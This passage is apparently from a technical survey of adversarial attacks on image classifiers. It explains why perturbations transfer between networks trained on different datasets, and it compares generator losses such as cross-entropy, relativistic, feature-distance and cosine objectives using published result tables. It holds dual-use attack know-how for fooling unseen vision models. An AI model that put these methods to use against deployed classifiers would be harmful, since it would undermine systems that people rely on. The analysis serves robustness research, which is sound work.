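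The surrogate and the victims were all trained on the same 800 classes, so the layer test alone does not show which layer is best for a foreign dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues repeated it on victims trained on other datasets. For the fine-grained sets of birds, cars and aircraft, 14 × 14 maps were again clearly the best. For the coarse-grained sets, they had no clear advantage over 28 × 28 maps.

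Image size may explain part of this difference. Each position in a 14 × 14 map corresponds to a 16-pixel-wide patch, which is a small part of an ImageNet photograph but half the width of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image. The attack was also weak on some of the coarse-grained sets, which makes its layers hard to rank. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached the requested class on 11.76% of CIFAR-10 images and 6.69% of STL-10 images, where the chance rate is 10%, and on 19.26% of SVHN images.

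### Vision transformers

The result for 14 × 14 maps does not carry over directly to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers update the tokens but usually keep their number the same. With 16 × 16 patches, a 224 × 224 image gives a 14 × 14 grid of patch tokens at every layer, so the size of the grid does not indicate a layer's depth.

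In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained generators against two transformers that had learned from ImageNet images without labels. DINO had learned by matching different views of the same image, and MAE by filling in hidden patches. Transfer to other ImageNet classifiers tended to increase with depth up to layer 10, then dropped at layer 11, the last. The best features were thus much nearer the output than in ResNet-50.

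The choice of features within a layer also affected transfer. A transformer computes a "query" and a "key" for every token and compares them to determine how much each token draws on the others. Attacks on DINO's keys and MAE's queries transferred better than attacks on the complete tokens, which are the closest equivalent to attacks on a whole feature map.

These two transformers differ from the convolutional surrogates in training as well as architecture. A network trained without labels does not learn to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, so its features may stay general in deeper layers. Wu and colleagues compared layers only in the two label-free transformers, so their results cannot separate the effect of training without labels from that of the architecture.

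Attacking layer 10 of both transformers together, without an optional weighting of the features, fooled three CUB-200-2011 bird classifiers on 66% to 80% of images. Late transformer features can therefore be useful beyond ImageNet, although this test did not compare them with earlier features.

A different pattern appears in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, where Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked DINOv2 ViT-S, a small transformer with 12 layers. They kept its weights fixed and trained a classifier on its features for PascalVOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The attack did not use the classifier. It moved one layer's features away from their original values, for either the patch tokens or the class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. The classifier's accuracy was 96.3% without an attack, and the table gives its accuracy after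 attacks on selected layers.

| Layer attacked | Attack on the class token | Attack on the patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 89.8% | 72.6% |
| 6 | 91.1% | 60.7% |
| 8 | 64.1% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| 12 | 7.5% | 0.1% |

Attacks on the middle layers were the least effective, and Pulfer and colleagues do not explain why. Attacks on the last layers were the most effective, as expected, since the classifier takes its input from the last layer. The attacker had the same transformer that the victim was built on, so the results measure how strongly a change at each layer affects the output of that network. Transfer to a different network also depends on how similar the two networks' features are.

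## Why a perturbation can carry over to another dataset

The middle layers of a surrogate respond to textures and parts that appear in photographs of almost anything. A victim trained on other photographs may respond to them too, and the usual explanation of transfer between datasets starts from this overlap. It has three premises:

1. Networks trained on different images learn some of the same features.
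2. A small pixel change that disturbs those features in the surrogate also disturbs them in the victim.
3. The victim's decision depends on the features that the change disturbs.

If all three hold, the change can alter the victim's answer, but it will fail if the disturbance is too weak to push the image across a boundary between two of the victim's classes. For a targeted attack, the disturbance must also favour one particular class over all the others.

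### Shared features

Nakka and Salzmann's filter visualisations are direct evidence that networks trained on different datasets learn some of the same features. Their successful attack on ImageNet networks using a surrogate trained on X-rays is indirect evidence.

The overlap can be small, however, because training favours only features that help with the task. A classifier of house numbers has little use for a fur detector. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate parts of the input. A perturbation computed on one will not transfer to the other, but a perturbation computed on a model that uses the whole input should transfer to both. By the same reasoning, perturbations should transfer better from a surrogate trained on ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes to a narrow classifier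 than in the other direction, but the thought experiment provides no measurements.

### Shared sensitivity to small changes

Two networks can both detect feathers and still react to different small changes in the pixels. To measure how many directions of perturbation fool both networks, Tramèr and colleagues looked for mutually orthogonal perturbations that fooled the first network on each MNIST digit. With two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 per digit, 25 of which also fooled the second network. With two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which about 2 transferred.

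All these networks had learned the same ten digits from the same collection, yet most of the directions found on the convolutional surrogate failed against the other network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, without adding or removing features of the data. An attack that only raises the surrogate's loss is not designed to avoid these blind spots. They may partly explain why the iterative attack tested by Naseer and colleagues nearly always reached its target on the surrogate but hardly ever on the victim.

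### The victim's use of the features

Even a large disturbance can be harmless if it affects features that the victim ignores. Let h be the list of numbers that enters the victim's last layer, and let w_a and w_b be the weights with which that layer computes the logits of classes a and b. If a perturbation changes h by Δh, the lead of class b over class a changes by

(w_b − w_a) · Δh

This product is zero if Δh is orthogonal to the difference between the two sets of weights, however large Δh is. Disturbing the response to wheels therefore has little effect on an aircraft classifier that relies on windows.

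An untargeted attack succeeds if any other class b scores higher than the correct one, but a targeted attack needs the requested class to score higher than all the others. If the surrogate lacks that class, its logits give little information about how to raise the class's score, which helps explain why CGNC barely beat chance on bird classifiers.

The perturbation must also be large enough. Tramèr and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from MNIST digits to the class boundaries of two neural networks. In the direction of the attack, the nearest boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the two networks' boundaries differed by only 0.32, so a perturbation of length 5 would usually cross both. These distances can be compared because both networks separate the same digits. A furniture classifier has no boundary between two bird species, so its boundaries are a poor guide to how large a perturbation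 a bird classifier can withstand.

Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations for why perturbations transfer. The four below were developed with models that share a task, so applying them to models with disjoint label sets needs further justification.

### Directions between class means

Tramèr and colleagues looked for properties of the data that would guarantee transfer. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they averaged the images in each class and took half the difference:

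d = ½ · (average image of class +1 − average image of class −1)

The perturbation moves every image a fixed distance along d, towards the average of the other class. Computing it requires labelled images but no surrogate model.

To see why this could fool many kinds of model, write a classifier as f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where φ stands for everything before the last layer. The two classes also have averages in the space of φ, and d_φ is half the difference between them. If the classifier is accurate, w usually points at least partly along d_φ. The effect of a pixel perturbation r on the features can be split into two parts:

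φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α · d_φ + β · d_⊥

Here d_⊥ is orthogonal to d_φ and has the same length. If α is large in the direction of the wrong class and β is small, shifting an image along the difference between average images shifts its features mostly along the difference between average features, and the score moves towards the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that under these conditions the perturbation fools the classifier with non-zero probability. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't include a success rate.

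They tested the perturbation on classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s, with a perturbation length of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Meets the condition on φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | no |

The convolutional network was the least affected and the only one that did not meet the condition. The explanation is therefore weakest for the type of network that most attacks in this literature target.

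The theorem is also hard to extend to datasets with disjoint labels. An attacker with photographs of furniture can compute the difference between the average chair and the average table. This difference would mislead a bird classifier only if the classifier's layers turned it into a shift between two species of bird, and nothing in the theorem makes that likely. The furniture and bird differences might partly overlap, for example if both were mainly a change in background brightness, but that would be a coincidence of the two datasets.

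Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case in which transfer fails even though the models share their images and labels. When they trained a linear and a quadratic model on ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the two. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the digit every time from the sign of the product, but a linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel predicts the digit by itself.

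After training on the altered images, both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but the attacks did not transfer between them. Changing the digit's shape fooled only the linear model, and changing the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic model. The clue in the central pixels was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether natural datasets contain anything similar. Still, if two models can rely on different features after training on identical images, two networks trained on different images may too.

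### Predictive but non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute transfer to patterns in the data that help with classification but are easy to disrupt. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

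average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

so that its value tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive under the worst allowed change to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Non-robust features can look like noise to a person.

To test whether classifiers really learn from non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

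1. They took an image, for example of a dog, and chose another class, for example "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier label the image "cat".
3. They stored the altered image, which still looked like a dog to a person, with the label "cat".
4. They repeated this for the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the result and tested it on ordinary, unaltered images.

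In one version, the new class was random. In the other, every image of a given class received the same new class, so all dogs might become cats. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

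The fixed version is the more demanding test because a classifier that learned from the visible content would learn to call dogs "cat" and then mislabel the dogs in the test set. The new classifier reached 43.7% accuracy on ten classes, so it had learned a good deal from the perturbations themselves. In the random version, the perturbations may also have added a little visible evidence for the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found this could account for a small part of the accuracy.

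Their explanation of transfer follows from this result. Non-robust features belong to the data distribution, so classifiers trained on separate samples from it are likely to learn similar ones. To test this, they trained five architectures on a relabelled set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from this set. They also report that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and that a classifier could not learn to generalise from these.

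When two datasets have disjoint labels, a feature can be useful in one and useless in the other, because usefulness is measured by the average of y · f(x), which depends on both the images and the labels. Suppose a faint pattern in fur helps a surrogate to recognise cats. If the pattern does not help to distinguish bird species, training does not encourage a bird classifier to use it, and a perturbation that adds the pattern may have no effect. If a similar pattern occurs in the down of one species, the classifier may have learned to associate it with that species. The perturbation can then change the predicted label, although the attacker was aiming for "cat" and cannot tell which species the classifier will predict.

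The account can therefore explain untargeted transfer between datasets with disjoint label sets if some non-robust features are useful in both. It is much less useful to an attacker who wants a specific class, because knowing which surrogate class a feature is linked to does not tell the attacker which victim class it is linked to. The relabelling experiment cannot show how many features are useful in both datasets, because the old and new classifiers had the same classes.

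In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features remain useful when the training method changes. They rebuilt the images of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes) in two versions. One kept the features an ordinary classifier uses, and they treated these as non-robust. The other kept the features used by a classifier trained to withstand perturbations, and they treated these as robust.

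Li and colleagues then trained networks on each version, either with labels or with one of three label-free methods: matching different views of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. To measure how useful each network's features were, they put a linear classifier on top of the network. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images, so a score of 1 means the two were equal.

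On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust version scored 0.645 when training used labels but 0.141 when it used noise removal, while the robust version scored 0.880 and 0.861. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four training methods was 0.307 for the non-robust version and 0.791 for the robust one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, and report that adversarial examples hardly transfer between methods.

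The low scores also have a less drastic explanation. The non-robust version contains only the features that one classifier trained with labels was using, so a label-free method may rely on other fragile features that the rebuilding left out. But the robust version also came from a classifier trained with labels, and it kept most of its value, so the rebuilding cannot be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues' label-free surrogates succeeded against bird classifiers, which suggests that perturbations can transfer between methods.

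If non-robust features often stop being useful when only the training method changes, they are an uncertain basis for transfer when the images and classes change too. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust version with label-free methods were still largely vulnerable to strong attacks, which may be more relevant here. Visible, widely useful features can therefore still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Ordinary textures shared by many datasets could let a perturbation transfer from one classifier to another even if the noise-like features were entirely different.

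### Interference between overlapping features

A network layer often has to represent more features than it has numbers. It can do so by assigning each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this overlap. If a layer stores feature i with strength a_i along a direction v_i of length 1, a later layer that reads feature j obtains

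v_j · h = a_j + the sum over all other features i of a_i · (v_j · v_i)

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose a combination of small changes whose interference adds up.

Stevinson and colleagues studied a small linear network in which each input number is evidence for one class. The correct label is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input x into a shorter list h = W_e x and computes the logit of class c as w_c · h. There are more classes than numbers in h, so the class directions w_c must overlap.

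The best attack on this network has a simple form. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the lead of class k over class j by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

and W_eᵀ is the transpose of W_e, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. For a δ of fixed length, this product is largest when δ points along g.

Now take a second network whose internal directions are all rotated or reflected by a matrix Q. Such a matrix is orthogonal, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity and that it preserves lengths and angles. The second network has W_e′ = Q W_e and w_c′ = Q w_c for every class c. Its best attack direction is

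g′ = (Q W_e)ᵀ (Q w_k − Q w_j) = W_eᵀ QᵀQ (w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j) = g

The two networks therefore have the same best attack directions. The proof is sound, but the assumption is very strong. Q rotates both the stored features and the weights applied to them, so the two networks give the same logits for every input. Any input perturbation would affect them equally, whether or not their features overlapped.

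The experiments are more informative because their networks were only approximately alike. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and tested 45 pairs of networks in each of three settings. In the uncorrelated setting, each input was active independently of the others. In the paired setting, each input of one class was active together with an input of another class. In the global setting, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together. The similarity figures below come from networks with six classes and two internal numbers. They measure how closely the angles between class directions agree, where 1 is perfect agreement.

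| Input correlations | Similarity of class directions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 98% ± 11% |
| Paired | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 33% ± 18% |
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 5% ± 5% |

The transfer rate rose with the similarity of the networks' class directions. The rates varied widely, especially in the paired setting, so the average poorly predicts the rate for any one pair. Even the 5% figure comes from networks that had learned the same task from the same distribution. Shared data helped only when correlations in the data largely determined how the networks arranged their features.

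These toy networks differ greatly from image classifiers trained on different datasets. Their inputs are already sorted by class, they have no layers that turn pixels into textures and parts, and the two networks in each pair share the same classes and data distribution. The proposition also matches each class direction in one network with the direction of the same class in the other, but a furniture classifier and a bird classifier have no classes in common to match.

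Stevinson and colleagues also studied real image classifiers, but measured the structure of attacks rather than transfer rates. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compressed the input to the last layer to between two and ten numbers. With two numbers, the overlap between class directions accurately predicted how an attack affected the other classes (correlation 0.89). With ten, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet in a related test the networks were almost equally vulnerable at both sizes, with 11.5% accuracy under attack for two numbers and 13.8% for ten. Overlap between class directions therefore cannot explain most of the vulnerability of the wider networks, though overlap in earlier layers might contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

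Another test by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that the dataset alone does not determine how a model arranges classes. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged its classes similarly from one training run to the next, with easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. Transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 made almost no errors, and the order of the classes varied at random between runs.

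When the two datasets share no labels, this account seems more promising if it is applied to features in the middle layers, such as textures, rather than to classes. Two networks might store such features with similar overlaps because the same textures tend to occur together in many kinds of photograph. Testing this would require identifying the features in each network, and Stevinson and colleagues have only begun to explore how to do that.

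### Pixel changes and changes to hidden activations

A perturbation can have the same effect on two networks even if their internal activations look completely different. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks that change the input (data-space attacks) can transfer, while attacks that directly change a hidden layer's activations (representation-space attacks) usually cannot unless the two networks arrange their activations in similar ways.

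Two tiny networks show how a change to the pixels can transfer when a change to the hidden numbers does not. Each network computes two hidden numbers from an image, one for redness and one for roundness, and outputs the redness. The first network stores redness in position 1 and reads its output from there, while the second uses position 2. Making the pixels redder raises both outputs equally. Adding 1 to position 1 raises the first network's output but not the second's, because the second network does not read position 1.

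In general, let the first network be f(x) = w · φ(x), and let the second have hidden activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes of coordinates cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, including every perturbed image. If an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the hidden activations of both networks, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), which generally differ.

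If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the perturbation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of its effect is about √(2/(πH)) times the best attack's effect on the first network, where H is the number of values in the hidden layer. This is about 3.5% for a ResNet-18, whose last layer takes 512 values as input.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They searched for a single change that would move 20 images of one class to a chosen target class, computing it on one, three, five or seven of the networks. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the remaining networks. Changes to hidden activations worked on the networks used to compute them but rarely on the others. Attacks on the first layer tested did sometimes transfer, possibly because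 the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

The pixel changes were large. Gupta and colleagues tested limits from 0.25 to 1.0, and if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about four times the common budget of 16/255. The networks also shared their architecture, training images and classes, which makes the success of the pixel attacks less surprising. The failure of the activation attacks is more striking, because even these closely matched networks had incompatible activations. In a further experiment, activation attacks did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same starting model, which suggests that inherited weights can keep activations aligned.

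These results may seem to rule out attacks with a feature-level objective, but such attacks never insert activations into the victim. They use the surrogate's feature map f_l to choose a pixel change, for example by solving

maximise ‖ f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x) ‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker submits only the image x + δ, and the victim computes its own features from it. This is a data-space attack in Gupta and colleagues' terms, even though its loss is computed from a hidden layer.

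The two networks do not need to store their features in the same positions either. If the victim's activations are those of the surrogate rotated by an orthogonal matrix Q, a pixel change moves them by

‖ Q f_l(x + δ) − Q f_l(x) ‖ = ‖ f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x) ‖

which is exactly how far it moves the surrogate's. An attack that disturbs the surrogate's features then disturbs the victim's equally, although copying the surrogate's disturbed activations into the victim would probably achieve nothing.

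Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and networks trained on different images may lack some of each other's features. Perturbing pixels therefore makes transfer possible but does not ensure it. The iterative attack that Naseer and colleagues tested also changed only pixels, yet it hardly ever reached its target on the victim. It differed from a feature-level attack in computing its loss from the surrogate's class scores.

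## Label-level and feature-level objectives compared

Perturbation generators for untargeted attacks share most of their training procedure and differ mainly in the loss, which a label-level objective computes from the surrogate's logits and a feature-level objective from an earlier layer. CD-AP, from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, is a label-level attack. Nakka and Salzmann's attack, which later papers call LTP, is feature-level. Both train a generator much as Poursaeed and colleagues did, except that it outputs a whole new image G(x). Each pixel of G(x) is clipped to within ε of the original image x to give the altered image x′. Both x and x′ are then fed to the surrogate to compute the loss.

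### Losses computed from class scores

The simplest label-level objective is cross-entropy, the loss that Nakka and Alahi list for GAP, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. Let a′ be the surrogate's logits for the altered image and y the correct class. The loss is

CE(a′, y) = −log p′_y, where p′_y = exp(a′_y) / (sum over all classes k of exp(a′_k))

Here p′_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. Training raises the loss, which lowers this probability. The surrogate's predicted class for the clean image can replace y, so the attacker needs a network that outputs class scores but does not need labelled images.

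The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit of class i is

p′_i − [i = y]

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Following the gradient one layer further back gives its effect on features. Let h be the list of numbers that enters the last layer, and w_i the weights with which that layer computes the logit of class i. The gradient with respect to h is

sum over all classes i of p′_i · (w_i − w_y)

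Cross-entropy pushes the feature vector h only along differences between the surrogate's class weight vectors. A surrogate with K classes has at most K − 1 independent differences. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes and a 2,048-dimensional h, so more than half of the independent directions in h receive no push. If a bird classifier relies on a feature in one of those directions, the loss does not train the generator to disturb it.

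CD-AP replaces cross-entropy with a relativistic loss, which also takes into account the logits a of the clean image:

RCE(a′, a, y) = CE(a′ − a, y)

The loss is high if the perturbation lowers the correct class's score by more than it lowers the others. Its gradient has the same form as before, r_i − [i = y], but r is now the softmax of the changes in the logits rather than of the logits themselves. If the perturbation has not yet changed the logits, every r_i equals 1/K.

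The three-class example from the first section shows the difference. The correct class is cat, and the logits are 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2.0 for truck.

| Gradient at the start | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.426 | +0.425 | +0.001 |
| Relativistic | −0.667 | +0.333 | +0.333 |

Cross-entropy pushes the image towards "dog", the runner-up class, and barely towards "truck". The relativistic loss pushes towards both equally, so it depends less on which classes are similar in the surrogate model.

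The relativistic loss also gives a much stronger gradient than cross-entropy for images that the surrogate classifies confidently. If a network with 1,000 classes gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the gradient for that class starts at −0.01 with cross-entropy and −0.999 with the relativistic loss. *Cross-Domain Transferability* also claims a stronger gradient for images that the surrogate already gets wrong, but p′_y is often small for those images, and both gradients are then close to −1.

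An experiment in the same paper changed only the loss. Both generators were trained on paintings, with an ImageNet ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The relativistic loss increased the share of images whose predicted label changed from 78.96% to 85.88% on VGG-19 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121. These victims were also trained on ImageNet, so the gain of seven to nine points may not hold for victims trained on other data.

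### Losses computed from feature maps

LTP trains the generator to maximise the squared distance between the surrogate's feature maps for the clean and altered images:

‖ f_l(x′) − f_l(x) ‖²

No class appears in this formula. Its gradient with respect to the altered feature map is 2 · (f_l(x′) − f_l(x)), which pushes every value further in the direction it has already moved. Strengthening a feature raises the loss as much as weakening it by the same amount. The gradient is zero if x′ equals x, so an attack has to start from an image that differs slightly from the original. A generator with random starting weights already produces such an image.

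Because the loss squares each change, a value that changes by 10 contributes a hundred times as much as one that changes by 1. A generator can therefore do well on this objective by changing a few responsive channels by a large amount, which may be why LTP left most of the 512 channels in the attacked VGG-16 layer nearly unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues used a different measure in their attack, BIA. They assumed that the attacker knows only ImageNet and trained a generator to disrupt low-level features. According to Nakka and Alahi's comparison of the losses, BIA minimises the cosine similarity of the two feature maps:

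f_l(x) · f_l(x′) / ( ‖f_l(x)‖ ‖f_l(x′)‖ )

If a perturbation doubled every value in the feature map, the squared distance would be large but the cosine similarity would stay at 1. To lower the cosine similarity, the generator has to change how strong the features are relative to each other. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After a ReLU, the cosine similarity cannot fall below 0, and it reaches 0 only if no position in the feature map is positive for both the original and the altered image.

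Nakka and Alahi's own attack, NAT, applies the squared distance to a single channel j:

‖ f_l^j(x′) − f_l^j(x) ‖²

Each channel needs its own generator, so they first trained 512 generators for one layer of VGG-16, each on about 3% of the ImageNet training images. This took about 128 hours of computation, at 15 minutes per generator. They then fully trained the 40 that transferred best to DenseNet-121. An attacker with one attempt uses the top-ranked generator, while an attacker who can query the victim model tries the 40 in ranked order until one works.

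### A two-feature example

A small example shows how these objectives can lead to different perturbations. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x = (0.3, 0.2), which are also its features. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.4. The surrogate's label depends only on the sign of the first number, and the victim's only on the sign of the second.

A label-level attack lowers the first number as far as possible, to −0.1. The second number does not affect the surrogate's logits, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 0.2. The surrogate misclassifies the altered image, (−0.1, 0.2), but the victim's prediction does not change. Cross-entropy and the relativistic loss give the same result.

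The squared distance is largest when both numbers change by the full 0.4. Four altered images achieve this, each with a squared distance of 0.32:

| Altered image | Fools the surrogate | Fools the victim |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | no | no |
| (0.7, −0.2) | no | yes |
| (−0.1, 0.6) | yes | no |
| (−0.1, −0.2) | yes | yes |

The objective ranks the four candidates equally, although only two of them fool the victim classifier. If the attack picks one at random, it succeeds half the time.

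The cosine reaches its minimum of −1 when the altered image points in the opposite direction from the original. With this budget, the attacker can reach (−0.1, −0.067), which is −1/3 times the original. Both signs are reversed, so both networks change their answers. This point is closer to the original than the four corners are, so an attack that maximizes squared distance would not choose it.

The choice of channel limits how well a single-channel objective can work. Attacking the first number never changes the victim's answer. Attacking the second can, but −0.2 and 0.6 score equally well on the objective, and again only one of them fools the victim.

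Whether minimizing cosine similarity fools the victim here depends on the budget. If each number could change by only 0.21, a perturbation could still flip the victim's answer by lowering the second number to −0.01. But the cosine would be lowest at (0.09, 0.41), where the second number has risen and the victim's answer is unchanged. Real feature maps after a ReLU also have no negative values, so a perturbation can't reverse a feature's sign as it does in this example. The example therefore shows that a feature-level loss can disturb features the surrogate's decision ignores, but it doesn't establish that cosine similarity is the better loss in general.

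Suppose the input also has a third number, 0.1, and a new victim classifies inputs only by the sign of that number. The surrogate computes no feature from the third number, so changing it has no effect on the surrogate's logits, the squared distance or the cosine, and the gradient with respect to it is zero under every objective. A perturbation of just over 0.1 would fool the victim, but the surrogate's gradient does not indicate this change. A generator might still change the third number by accident, much as random noise would.

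The same failure can occur if the surrogate computes the feature but discards it before the attacked layer. A network might detect the direction of fine stripes in an early layer and then merge all directions into a general response to stripes. An attack on a later layer could disturb this response without changing the stripe direction that the victim depends on.

### Generators trained with a chest X-ray surrogate

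In CD-AP's hardest tests, neither the surrogate nor the generator was trained on the victim's data. The surrogate was the chest X-ray network ChexNet, the generators were trained on comics or chest X-rays, and the victims were ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share of predicted labels that changed.

| Budget | Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
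| 10/255 | generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| 10/255 | generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| 16/255 | Gaussian noise | 33.80% | 25.76% | 23.30% |
| 16/255 | generator trained on comics | 67.75% | 51.78% | 50.37% |
| 16/255 | generator trained on X-rays | 62.14% | 34.49% | 31.81% |
| 32/255 | Gaussian noise | 61.07% | 47.21% | 39.90% |
| 32/255 | generator trained on comics | 87.90% | 71.91% | 71.85% |
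| 32/255 | generator trained on X-rays | 88.12% | 62.17% | 59.49% |

The paper's conclusion cites success rates of about 88% and 72% for these attacks, but those figures come from the largest perturbation budget, at which noise alone changes 40% to 61% of the labels. At a budget of 10/255, the generator trained on X-rays outperformed noise by less than four percentage points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Attacks trained with a label-level loss can therefore transfer from X-rays to everyday photographs, but only weakly on two of the three victim models.

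Nakka and Salzmann repeated this kind of test with three losses, using the same generator architectures as the earlier attacks and a perturbation limit of 10/255. The table shows the share of labels changed, averaged over five ImageNet victim classifiers.

| Images used to train the generator | GAP (cross-entropy) | CD-AP (relativistic) | LTP (feature distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 paintings | 68.0% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
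| 10,000 paintings | 68.0% | 54.1% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 comics | 60.9% | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| 10,000 comics | 60.9% | 52.1% | 69.0% |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | 37.1% | 34.5% | 60.4% |

Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective when the surrogate was trained on different data from the target. Feature distance was best in every row, but its lead over cross-entropy depended heavily on the generator's training images, ranging from less than 3 points with 80,000 paintings to more than 23 with chest X-rays.

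The relativistic loss did worse than plain cross-entropy in every row, although it did better with an ImageNet surrogate. Its advantage does not seem to carry over to a surrogate trained for a very different task.

The two papers also report very different results for CD-AP. For a generator trained on paintings against ChexNet, with DenseNet-121 as the victim and a budget of 10/255, *Cross-Domain Transferability* reports 29.00% changed labels and Nakka and Salzmann report 55.3%. The first figure comes from 50,000 test images and the second from 5,000, but a smaller sample would not normally produce such a large difference. Training details can evidently affect the results more than the choice between two losses does.

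Nakka and Salzmann also attacked object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label each box. Their surrogates were ImageNet classifiers and the victims were four detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, so the surrogates and victims performed different tasks. The detectors' mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100, was 62.7 without an attack. With generators trained on comics and a budget of 16/255, it fell to 22.2 with cross-entropy, 21.1 with the relativistic loss and 10.0 with feature distance. Feature distance's advantage was less consistent for individual surrogates. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a generator trained on ImageNet, the relativistic loss lowered the score to 9.7 and feature distance lowered it to 10.2.

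### Victims trained on birds, cars and aircraft

Zhang and colleagues report that their methods beat earlier attacks by up to 7.71% on average for coarse-grained datasets and 25.91% for fine-grained ones. Nakka and Alahi compared more attacks on three fine-grained datasets, CUB-200-2011, FGVC Aircraft and Stanford Cars. They used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255. For each dataset, they attacked a ResNet-50 and two SE networks, which rescale whole channels according to the image's content.

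The table shows the victims' accuracy after one attempt per image, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last three columns show each architecture's average across the three datasets. FACL is a later feature-level attack that separates features by frequency.

| Attack | All nine victims | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.81% | 91.24% | 90.74% | 90.45% |
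| GAP | 69.78% | 70.44% | 68.29% | 70.61% |
| CD-AP | 70.67% | 71.94% | 64.10% | 75.96% |
| BIA | 50.93% | 33.65% | 61.08% | 58.07% |
| LTP | 50.06% | 24.10% | 59.94% | 66.14% |
| FACL | 44.05% | 23.68% | 53.93% | 54.55% |
| NAT | 40.94% | 30.23% | 40.72% | 51.88% |

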